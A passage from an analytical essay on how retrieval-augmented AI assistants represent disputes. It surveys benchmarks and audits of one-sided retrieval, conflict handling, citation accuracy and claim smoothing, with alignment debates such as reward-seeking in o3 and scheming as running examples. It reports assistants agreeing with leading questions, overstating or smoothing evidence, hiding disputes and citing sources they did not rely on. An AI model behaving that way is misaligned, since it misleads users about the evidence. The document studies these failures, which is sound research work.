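Ordinary ranking would choose A and B, which happen to represent both sides. MMR chooses A and C. It leaves out B, the reply to A, because a good reply discusses the same things as the argument it answers and so looks redundant. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) make this objection to MMR in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. The objection seems right, at least for debates in which the two sides share a vocabulary. Removing near-duplicates may well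 help when opponents use very different language.

### How often search finds more than one side

Two benchmarks from 2024 measured which documents and viewpoints retrievers find. Neither tested alignment research, and the retrievers they tested are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's products. The benchmarks are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes retrievers make.

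Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, built the first benchmark, PIR, from six existing datasets. One of these contained short claims for and against debatable propositions, with equal numbers on each side. The researchers entered neutral queries into six retrievers. When a retriever found a relevant claim, the claim was on the supporting side 58.5% of the time on average, and 66.1% of the time for the most lopsided retriever. (One retriever's figures for the two sides add up to more than 100%. Leaving it out gives an average of 59%.)

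Asking for a particular side helped less than a user might expect. When Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to find a claim that supported or opposed the proposition, the best retriever on the same dataset scored 52.1% on their measure of how often a correct claim appeared in the top five results. They suggest that the one or two words naming the side have little effect on the vector of the whole query. A user who searches for "arguments against the counting argument" may therefore get passages that support it.

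Chen and Choi's benchmark, BERDS, has about 3,200 questions from debate websites and opinion surveys, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. Each question has a list of perspectives, 2.3 on average. A retriever returns five passages of 100 words, and a language model checks whether they contain every perspective on the list. The best combination of retriever and corpus found every perspective for about 40% of the questions. About two thirds of its passages contained a listed perspective, so it was much better at finding relevant passages than at covering the whole list.

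Chen and Choi then tried to separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the ranking. They pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers and checked whether every perspective appeared somewhere in the pool.

| Corpus | All perspectives in the best retriever's top five | All perspectives in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18% | 63% |
| Snapshot of the web | 40% | 89% |
| Pages from Google results | 35% | 81% |

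A set of five passages will naturally cover fewer perspectives than a pool of hundreds, but most of these questions have only two, so five passages should be enough. When a perspective was missing from the five, it was usually available on the web, but the retrievers ranked it too low. Wikipedia more often lacked it.

Re-ranking with MMR improved coverage in only four of eight combinations of retriever and corpus. Another method, in which GPT-4 wrote several possible perspectives on the question and the software searched for each one separately, improved it in six. The gains were mostly small. For example, with one of the better retrievers on the web snapshot, coverage rose from 30.6% to 33.7%.

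The retrievers also tended to return passages that agreed with the query. When Chen and Choi entered "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" instead of a neutral question, the results shifted towards that view, and the opposite statement shifted them the other way. This could help explain why leading questions produce one-sided answers. But in the medical study by Wong and colleagues, some answers left out a controversy that their own sources discussed, so the search cannot be the only cause of one-sided answers.

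The 40% figure is approximate because people sometimes disagreed about whether a passage expressed a given perspective, and the model that did the checking made mistakes. Most of the questions had just two sides. The dispute over reward-seeking and scheming has at least three separate questions, each with its own positions, and finding all of those positions is presumably harder. A deep research agent's repeated searches should help, but not by much if every query starts from the same assumption.

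### Measuring how far the passages are from the debate

Checking whether each position appears doesn't measure how often it appears, so one passage from a large camp and four from a small one would count as full coverage. The **Wasserstein distance** also accounts for proportions. It treats each set of opinions as piles of earth along a line and measures the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves.

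This example scores positions on the likelihood of losing control of AI from 0 (very unlikely) to 1 (very likely). The shares below are invented.

| Position | Share of researchers | Share of retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 80% |

Turning the second column into the third takes two moves. Moving the 20% at position 0 to position 0.5 adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the distance. Position 0.5 then holds 70% but should hold only 20%, so the other 50% moves to position 1, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total distance is 0.10 + 0.25 = **0.35**. A distance of 0 would mean that the passages match the researchers exactly, and 1 would mean that all the researchers are at one end and all the passages at the other.

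For positions in order along a line, the general formula is

*W*₁ = Σ |*F*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ| · (*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is a position, and *F*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are the shares of researchers and passages at or below it. In the example this is |0.2 − 0| × 0.5 + |0.7 − 0.2| × 0.5, which again gives 0.35.

If the retrieved shares were 1%, 1% and 98%, coverage would be perfect because every position would appear, but the distance would rise to 0.435. The distance measure requires someone to place the positions on a scale. That is reasonable for a forecast such as the probability of losing control, but it makes much less sense for whether the counting argument is sound, since two people can reject the argument for unrelated reasons without either being further along a scale than the other.

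### Searching by opinion

Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon used this distance to test a method they call opinion-aware RAG. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads each document and records its topics, how positive or negative the author feels about each one, how strongly, and details about the author. The software then splits the document into one entry per topic and stores these labels with the text. If a seller writes that they like a website's fees but hate its returns policy, the document becomes two entries, and a search about returns can find the complaint.

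The team compared opinion-aware RAG with ordinary RAG on the same material, online sellers' forum posts and reviews of three hotels. They scored each opinion from −30 to +30 and measured the distance between the retrieved opinions and those in the whole corpus. Opinion-aware RAG reduced the distance by 18% for the forum and by 24% to 48% for the hotels. Five of the researchers' colleagues then compared pairs of answers to the 48 forum questions without knowing which system had produced each answer, and preferred the opinion-aware answer 79.2% of the time. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 89.5%.

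Coverage of sellers' revenue bands fell by 13.0%, and coverage of their lengths of experience fell by 6.9%. The team found that ordinary RAG had reached a wider range of authors partly by retrieving off-topic posts. Among on-topic posts, both kinds of coverage improved. This makes the loss less worrying, but a system that gets the mix of opinions right can still draw them from a narrower set of people.

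It's also unclear how much the opinion labels contributed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, just splitting the documents by topic produced a wider spread of opinions than the full method. This is encouraging for alignment research because splitting by topic is the easier part. For example, a long essay that discusses the counting argument, reward-seeking and the value of a pause could be split into three entries.

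The larger problem is that the method aims to match the corpus. Agrawal and colleagues treat the corpus as a sample of the population and acknowledge that the sample may be biased. The mix of opinions in the corpus is at least a reasonable target for hotel reviews, but an assistant that perfectly matched the Alignment Research Dataset would reproduce the emphasis on doom that the dataset's maintainers warn about. A document's tone is also a poor substitute for its position, because a paper can harshly criticize one safety technique and still express optimism about alignment as a whole.

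### Fixed places for each side

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to protect assistants against people who add accurate but one-sided documents to a corpus to tilt the answers. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 passages as for, against or neutral. The software then gives the model two passages for, two against and one neutral. If one kind runs short, it searches down to rank 50, and if that fails, it fills the empty places with the highest-ranking passages left. The system also instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides.

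The team tested this on 210 controversial questions. A separate model marked each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and the team averaged the marks. When the corpus was tilted most heavily in favour, the average was +0.373. The instruction alone lowered it to +0.256, the balanced selection alone to +0.153, and the two together to +0.024. The instruction probably did so little by itself because a model can't weigh evidence that the search didn't retrieve. The average is an imperfect measure, because it would also be near zero if half the answers argued for one side and half for the other.

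Yang and colleagues also compared balanced selection with MMR. When the corpus leaned against the proposition, answers were clearly more tilted with MMR (−0.148) than with balanced selection (+0.038). When the corpus leaned in favour, the difference was too small to be sure of. This partly supports the objection that variety of content differs from variety of stance.

Their most relevant result for ordinary use comes from a corpus that nobody had skewed. A language model acting as judge used a five-point scale to rate how well the answers covered the arguments. The average rose from 3.995 to 4.505 with the full system, while the rating for support from the sources barely changed. Two people who rated a sample of the answers also preferred the full system. But the full system added both the balanced selection and the instruction, so the improvement may not come from the selection alone.

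Reserving two places for each side is a poor rule for questions on which experts mostly agree. On whether current risk management techniques suffice, for example, it would give the model a falsely balanced set of documents. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by aiming for proportional representation, but their method needs a corpus with the right proportions. Neither method gives an assistant a way to determine what those proportions are among researchers.

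The labels "for" and "against" also fit some alignment research poorly. For example, the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking, not scheming, so they belong on neither side of the question "Will reinforcement learning produce schemers?" A classifier could easily label the paper "for", and the software would then give it one of the two places reserved for that side.

A position map might handle such cases better. The assistant could run a separate search for each position on the map. Chen and Choi did something similar with perspectives written by GPT-4, but here people who know the debate would supply the list. The assistant could also search for the named holders of each position if the corpus stores the author with every passage, as AlignmentSearch did. Work by Højmark and colleagues would then appear under the question they studied, and the designers would see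 a gap in the corpus when the search for a listed position returned nothing.

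## What assistants do when their sources disagree

Even when a search returns passages from both sides of a dispute, the answer can omit the disagreement. The model that writes the answer may report the disagreement, pick a side, blend the positions into one, or dismiss the older source as out of date. Each of these is right for some questions, depending on why the sources disagree.

### Five relations between sources

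*DRAGged into Conflicts*, a paper from Google and Bar-Ilan University, sorts the reasons sources disagree into five types. The researchers took 458 questions from existing datasets and collected about nine Google results for each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled how the results for each question related to one another and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. The resulting benchmark, CONFLICTS, pairs each type with the behaviour the researchers expect from an assistant.

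| Relation between sources | Questions | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without framing them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Report the debate and summarise the viewpoints neutrally |
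| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the most recent source |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source |

The annotators separated complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all of them at once. For example, public transport is faster in some cities and slower in others, so answers that differ in this way are complementary. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary searches.

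The team then gave several models the questions and search results under different instructions. In the ordinary condition, a model received only the question and the results. In another, it first classified the conflict and then answered with its label in view. In a third, it also received the annotators' label. The table gives the share of answers that matched the expected behavior for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode on.

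| Relation | Ordinary prompt | Classifies first | Told the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The model had by far the most trouble with conflicting opinions. The researchers read 40 of its failures and found that, when opinions conflicted, it either presented only one viewpoint or presented several but strongly favoured one. When a question had a settled answer, it often hedged or mentioned alternatives that it should have left out.

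Under the ordinary prompt, the same model's search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences it wrote across the whole benchmark. A checker measures support one sentence at a time, so a sentence in favour of fasting gets full credit even if no other sentence gives the case against. When the model classified the conflict first, its rate of expected behaviour on conflicting opinions doubled, but its support score was almost unchanged at 96.1%, so a developer who tracked only support would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

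Classifying first reduced expected behaviour on questions without a conflict by 3.7 points, or about six of the 161 questions. A model that checks for disagreement will sometimes detect it where there is none, which produces false balance.

### How much depends on the judge

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later reran the same questions and ordinary prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with thinking off, and got a much less alarming result in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*. When sources held conflicting opinions, 82.4% of answers to the ordinary prompt handled the disagreement as expected, rising to 97.1% when the model was given the correct label.

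Turning off thinking doesn't explain the difference, since the non-thinking version behaved as expected on 65.7% of all questions in the original experiments and 87.9% in the rerun. The hosted model may have changed between the two runs. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but Khatri and colleagues observe that their judge gave higher ratings.

It is hard to tell which set of ratings was more accurate. Each team compared its judge with people on 100 answers and found 89% agreement in the original study and 92% in the rerun. But people passed about 90% of the answers in the rerun's sample, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them almost as often. The judge in both studies also worked without seeing the search results, so it could assess whether an answer described a debate, but not whether that was the debate in the sources.

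The 36.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often assistants hide disputes, even for this one model. The benefit of knowing the right label is better supported, because it appeared in both studies. The benefit of the model's own label is less certain. In the rerun, one judge found that it raised expected behaviour over all questions from 87.9% to 91.6%, but a second judge found no improvement.

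A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right label for 70.0% of the questions, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its labels depended a little on the order of the search results. Shuffling the results changed the label for 9.4% of questions, while repeating an identical request changed it for 3.4%. An assistant that relied on these labels would occasionally report or omit a dispute because of how a search engine ranked the pages.

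### Classifying the alignment debates

CONFLICTS gives each question one label, but the debate over reward-seeking and scheming needs several. The question of whether the counting argument is sound falls under **conflicting opinions**, because fully accepting the argument is incompatible with fully accepting Belrose and Pope's case that it provides no evidence. The assistant should report both sides.

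Two findings on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking are **complementary**. Højmark and colleagues found an increase in a training run of o3, and vigji did not find one in Olmo 3. Both results can be true because the models and their training differed, so an assistant should report that the effect appeared in one model and not in the other.

The scheme has no good label for the question of whether reinforcement learning produces schemers. Researchers disagree about it, but a summary of their opinions would not be enough, because the user also needs to know that the o3 experiments could not test the question.

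The sources on whether alignment training carries over to new situations are mostly complementary, since the claims by Kutasov and colleagues and by Lindsey are compatible. An assistant might wrongly label the earlier claim "outdated" because both come from Anthropic and Lindsey's is newer. It would then follow the rule for outdated information, prefer Lindsey's December statement, and drop the evidence that some methods work. The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments with synthetic documents are also complementary because their designs differed enough, although they look more like conflicting research outcomes.

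An assistant could also make the reverse mistake and treat the counting argument as complementary, writing that "counting arguments give some reason to expect schemers, though they have limits". This seemingly fair compromise contradicts Belrose and Pope, who think the arguments give no reason at all.

Some systems do make this mistake. Khatri and colleagues tested decision models, which are fast, cheap classifiers, and in one experiment split the classification into a series of yes/no questions. One question was whether all the answers could be correct, and one classifier tended to return yes for contested topics almost as readily as for complementary ones. As a result, it labelled 89 of 102 conflicting-opinion questions as complementary. It did much better when it chose directly among the five labels, so designers can avoid this failure by asking for the label in one step.

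### The DeepTRACE audit

In CONFLICTS, researchers supply the sources. For the DeepTRACE audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues instead tested finished products that did their own searching, using their public websites as they stood in August 2025. Of the 303 questions they asked, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on public controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

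GPT-5 split each answer to a debate question into statements and labeled each one as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it, or neutral. The audit counts an answer as **one-sided** unless it has both agreeing and disagreeing statements. A language model also rated how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5. An answer is **overconfident** if it is one-sided and scores 5. The last two columns below cover all 303 questions.

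| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary search modes* | | | | |
| Bing Chat | 48.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| You.com | 51.6% | 19.4% | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 81.6% | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4% | 70.7% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| *Deep research agents* | | | | |
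| You.com ARI | 0.0% | not given | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

The paper counts nine systems, though its tables list these eleven products and modes. Its range of one-sided answers for deep research agents is 54.7% to 94.8%, which leaves out You.com's ARI, an agent that gave no one-sided answers. ARI also listed about 199 sources per answer, far more than any other system, but the paper does not examine whether this is why none of its answers were one-sided.

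Deep research changed the tone of answers more than their balance. In Perplexity's ordinary search mode, 98% of the one-sided answers received the top confidence score. In its deep research mode, only 9% of the one-sided answers did, but 63.1% of all answers were still one-sided. More cautious wording may make readers less certain, but they still don't learn the opposing view.

Accurate citations and balance did not go together in these products either. GPT-5's deep research mode had the most accurate citations but was often one-sided, while ARI had some of the least accurate citations but always included both sides.

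#### Errors and oddities in the figures

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The mismatch appears in both their preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The audit measures the share of an answer's statements that are relevant to the question, and the share of those relevant statements that no source supports. These two figures have no reason to add up to 100%, and for most systems in the table they don't, but they do for both GPT-5 modes and for ARI. In GPT-5's deep research mode, for example, 87.5% of statements were relevant and 12.5% of the relevant ones were unsupported. One such case could be a coincidence, but three suggest that someone may have calculated one figure from the other by mistake. GPT-5's low rate of unsupported statements is therefore weaker evidence than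 it appears. The problem doesn't affect the figures for one-sidedness.

#### What counts as one-sided

The measure of one-sidedness counts an answer as balanced even if it contains 40 statements in favour of a proposal and only one against, which gives long answers an advantage. Suppose every statement had an independent 2% chance of opposing the question's slant. Gemini's answers average 24 statements, and an answer of that length would include at least one opposing statement 38% of the time. For GPT-5's deep research mode, which averages 142 statements, the figure would be 94%. GPT-5 nevertheless gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions, so its result is worse than it looks in a comparison with Gemini.

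The measure is too harsh on answers that contain only neutral statements, because it counts them as one-sided even though they favour nobody. Copilot Think Deeper and Gemini had the highest one-sided rates among the deep research agents, but they averaged only about five and three relevant statements per answer, respectively. The measure may have counted some of their answers as one-sided because they contained too little to favour either side.

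The researchers compared the language model's ratings with human ratings and found correlations of 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for support. They report no such check for the sorting of statements into agreeing, disagreeing and neutral, though the one-sided rate depends on it. Other researchers have proposed more detailed measures, including *ConflictScore* (2026), which looks at how models handle conflicting evidence.

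### Leading questions and agreement with the user

Many of the audit's debate questions assumed one side's answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The instructions to the model that sorted the statements describe each query as "opinionated (on one side of an issue)". An assistant that gave reasons for that side was, in a sense, answering the question.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues attribute part of the one-sidedness to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. As an example, they asked GPT-5's deep research mode "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?" Each answer mostly argued for the side its question assumed. The answer against a ban cited a university where plastic bottle waste rose by 8.5% after bottled water was banned, because students bought other drinks. It also conceded that bottled water's environmental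 impact was real, but only in a sentence that called the impact modest. A model that sorts whole statements would probably count that sentence as an argument against a ban, so the score would not reflect the concession.

A pair like this can separate two causes of one-sidedness. If the answer changes sides with the question, the wording is probably responsible, but if it takes the same side both times, the model or its sources probably lean that way. The paper gives one pair as an illustration and doesn't report a rate for matched pairs across its debate questions, so readers can't tell from it how much of the 54.7% came from each cause.

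Chen and Choi's results on search and Wong and colleagues' results on medical answers make it more plausible that a question's wording affects the answer. Together they suggest that a leading question can change both what the search returns and what the model does with it.

A tester could ask an assistant three versions of a question about alignment: "Why will advanced AI scheme against its developers?", "Why are fears of AI scheming exaggerated?" and "Will training produce AI systems that scheme?" A faithful assistant could emphasise different arguments in each answer, but should give the same account of who disagrees and about what.

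It is debatable whether a one-sided answer to a leading question is a fault. Someone preparing for a debate may want only the arguments for one side, and an assistant that insisted on giving equal space to the other would be unhelpful. But another user who asks why advanced AI will scheme may not know that researchers dispute whether it will. An opening sentence noting the dispute would inform that user and barely inconvenience the debater.

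### Lost qualifications

An answer can include both sides of a dispute and still misreport them by broadening their claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They checked whether a summary turned a finding about particular participants into a statement about a whole category, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

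An accurate sentence about the o3 experiments would be "In one training run, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often." A summary could turn this into "Reinforcement learning makes models side with their graders", which is in the present tense and covers all models. It could go further and recommend that developers use less reinforcement learning. A careless reader of the paper might accept either as a paraphrase.

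Such changes were common in summaries by the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broader kinds of conclusion. The table shows how many summaries did, first with a simple request and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
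| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of these four models. When summarizing full medical articles, models had nearly five times the odds of including a broad conclusion that human experts had. That comparison covered only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts.

These models are now old, and a broader statement is not always wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original text without judging whether the evidence justified them. But even a reasonable generalisation can misrepresent a dispute. "o3 became more reward-seeking" and "Olmo 3 did not" are compatible, but an assistant that dropped the models' names would turn them into contradictory claims that reinforcement learning does and does not make models seek reward. An assistant could also create a false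 consensus by turning "some experts" into "experts".

One possible cause is that language models overrate general statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions and unqualified general statements more highly than both laypeople and experts did. The paper suggests that this may lead models to overuse such statements in summaries, but the difference in ratings does not establish that it does.

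#### Smoothing in research reports

Newer systems have a related problem when they combine many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines a claim as smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and at least some of them support it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

The SmoothScore method first extracts a report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, while another looks for anything that limits or contradicts it. The software groups this evidence by topic, and a model judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading, and 4 or more as severe.

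One report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than the design behind Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. One cited paper reported that people preferred images from its token-based model, but a table in the same paper showed that this model scored lower on an automated test than the Stable Diffusion model it was compared with. A checker looking for a supporting passage would approve the citation.

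The results below are for ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets.

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
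| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Gemini was the worst system on this set, as it was on the other three. Its reports were the longest and cited more documents than those of Luna or Sol. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth over disputes more, but within a single system the number of documents made almost no difference. Cutting the number of sources would therefore probably not help much.

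The differences between systems are more informative than the absolute rates. One agent's only task is to find a limit on each claim, and nearly every short conclusion omits some limit, so the method may penalise ordinary summarising. It may also be too lenient, because SmoothScore covers only the documents a report cites. If an assistant writing about scheming cited Carlsmith but never found Belrose and Pope, its report could present one side confidently and still score well.

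### Correct judgements that don't reach the answer

In CONFLICTS, models gave better answers when they first named the type of conflict, at least in the original study. This suggests that models can sometimes identify a dispute that they fail to report. A November 2026 study of frontier models found a similar gap when the question was whether anyone had already studied a research topic.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and the search tool excluded them, so from the models' position the questions were still open. Each model answered the question normally. In a fresh session, with the same retrieved papers, it also gave a yes-or-no judgement on whether anyone had studied it. The reporting gap is

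gap = share judged unstudied − share whose normal answer plainly says so

GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its normal answers stated this plainly, a gap of 90 points. The other five systems, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had gaps of at least 30 points. Typically, an answer acknowledged that the question was open and then described related work as having answered most of it.

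That usually wasn't reasonable caution, because the related work didn't come close to answering the question. Of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered it, 34 were wrong. The models themselves rejected 31 of those 34 claims when Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately.

Models were much better at reporting that a question had been studied. They reported this plainly in 88% to 100% of cases when the paper answering the question was among their sources. Across 22 models given the same papers, the reporting gap was also larger in more capable models (a correlation of 0.81), even though these models made more accurate judgements.

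These questions are about what researchers have studied, not what they disagree about, but the same failure could easily affect an answer about alignment. A user might ask whether anyone has shown that reinforcement learning produces schemers. The o3 experiments are closely related, but they could not identify schemers. An assistant might still reply that researchers have "partly confirmed" the idea, even if the same model would answer correctly when asked directly whether the experiments tested it. Closely related work had this effect in Zyskind's experiments, where replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic reduced the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%.

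Telling a model to state its judgement first helped only a little, because later sentences still made the question sound partly answered. Across the six systems, plain reporting rose from 52% to 63% when all of them read the same papers. Zyskind raised it to 92% with a fixed template, in which the model gave its separate judgement and then explained what the closest paper had left unanswered.

A similar template could state the type of dispute first and then build the rest of the answer from separate checks of each source. But the answer's accuracy would depend on the initial judgement. Astra was right about 98% of the open questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash named the correct type of conflict only 70% of the time. A rigid template would state many of those mistakes confidently in the first sentence.

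### Are assistants partial about AI?

An assistant answering a question about AI risk is itself an AI system, usually made by a company that sells AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI when they give advice and make estimates. Their 11 models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None could search, so the results reflect what the models had learned in training.

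The researchers first asked for five recommendations on subjects such as what to study or where to invest. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. This alone is not evidence of bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The questions also asked for the best or most promising current options, wording that may favour AI.

The other two experiments compared the models' estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% on average, and for closely matched jobs outside AI by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only a job's title to its AI counterpart, the estimate rose by about 10%, although the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was under 3%. The models also overestimated the number of qualifications awarded by AI degree programmes, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes. Every model leaned towards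 AI in both experiments.

This is good evidence that models overrate AI's economic appeal, but it doesn't show which side they would favour in an alignment debate. A model that overrates AI might play down its dangers, or it might overestimate how capable AI will become and so make the dangers sound more likely. In a retrieval assistant, the sources could counteract or reinforce either tendency, and the Alignment Research Dataset already leans towards pessimism.

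Trabelsi and colleagues' title swap could be adapted to test whether assistants report disputes about AI differently from disputes about other technologies. Researchers could write a set of sources that disagree about the risks of a new technology, call the technology AI in one version and something else in another, and give both versions to the same assistant. Because the versions would otherwise be identical, the sources' arguments could not explain a difference in how the assistant described the dispute.

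## How citation support is checked

To measure citation accuracy and unsupported statements, evaluators compare the sources each statement in an answer cites with the sources that support it. Deciding which sources support a statement requires judgement, and people and models often disagree about this.

### From an answer to a score

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used this procedure in their DeepTRACE audit:

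1. A language model splits the answer into statements and marks the ones relevant to the question, so that "That's a great question!" doesn't count as an unsupported claim.
2. Software fetches the full text of each source the answer lists.
3. Software records which statements cite which sources.
4. A model judge compares statements with sources, including sources that a statement doesn't cite, and marks each pair as supported or not.

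Splitting an answer into claims can introduce mistakes before the judge reads anything, because assistants sometimes attach a citation to a single word. Wallat and colleagues give the example of "tallest" in an answer about penguins, where the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting by judging whole sentences, and fails a sentence if any part of it fails. A sentence with four facts that pass and one that fails therefore scores zero, though it would score 4/5 if a checker split it.

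In the DeepTRACE audit, about 15% of web addresses returned an error because of a paywall or a missing page, and the researchers left those sources out. Some checkers read only the beginning of a long source. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that this makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is.

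Let *C*ᵢⱼ be 1 if statement *i* cites source *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S*ᵢⱼ be 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Then

citation accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *S*ᵢⱼ

unsupported share = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

Accuracy is the number of supported citations in the answer divided by the number of all citations in it. Thoroughness divides the same number of supported citations by the number the answer could correctly have made.

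In this invented example, an assistant makes four statements about reward-seeking and lists three sources: the o3 paper by Højmark and colleagues, a newsletter, and vigji's replication.

| Statement | o3 paper | Newsletter | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often. | cited, supports | supports | supports |
| A first replication on Olmo 3 did not find the effect. | cited | supports | cited, supports |
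| The o3 versions had received no safety training. | cited, supports | – | – |
| Most researchers now expect AI models to seek reward. | – | cited | – |

The answer has five citations, and in three of them the cited source supports the statement, so its accuracy is 3/5. There are six pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites three of them, so its thoroughness is 3/6. No source supports the last of the four statements, so the unsupported share is 1/4.

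The last sentence of this answer is the worst because it invents a consensus. If the assistant deleted that sentence's citation, accuracy would rise to 3/4, but the false consensus would remain and the unsupported share would stay at 1/4. The two figures therefore need to appear together. Low thoroughness is less worrying here, because the assistant could raise it by also citing the newsletter for the first statement, but a reader who already has the original paper would gain little.

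The support record also doesn't distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't address it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a relevant source, a calculus textbook, that defines it as an infinite one. An assistant might similarly claim that counting arguments give a reason to expect schemers and cite Belrose and Pope, who dispute this. In the support record, that citation would get the same 0 as a citation to a cookery page, although it reveals a dispute that the answer should have mentioned. Huang and colleagues use separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims, which suits disputed subjects better.

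### Correct citations that the model did not use

A source can support a statement without having influenced it. The support record therefore can't show whether a citation is faithful in the narrower sense used by Wallat and colleagues, which also requires the model to have relied on the source.

To test for this reliance, the researchers had Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write cited answers, answer questions from retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into a different passage and ran the question again. When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of the answers that repeated the statement. The headline figure of 57% is for relevant passages that the model had not cited before.

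Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still there.

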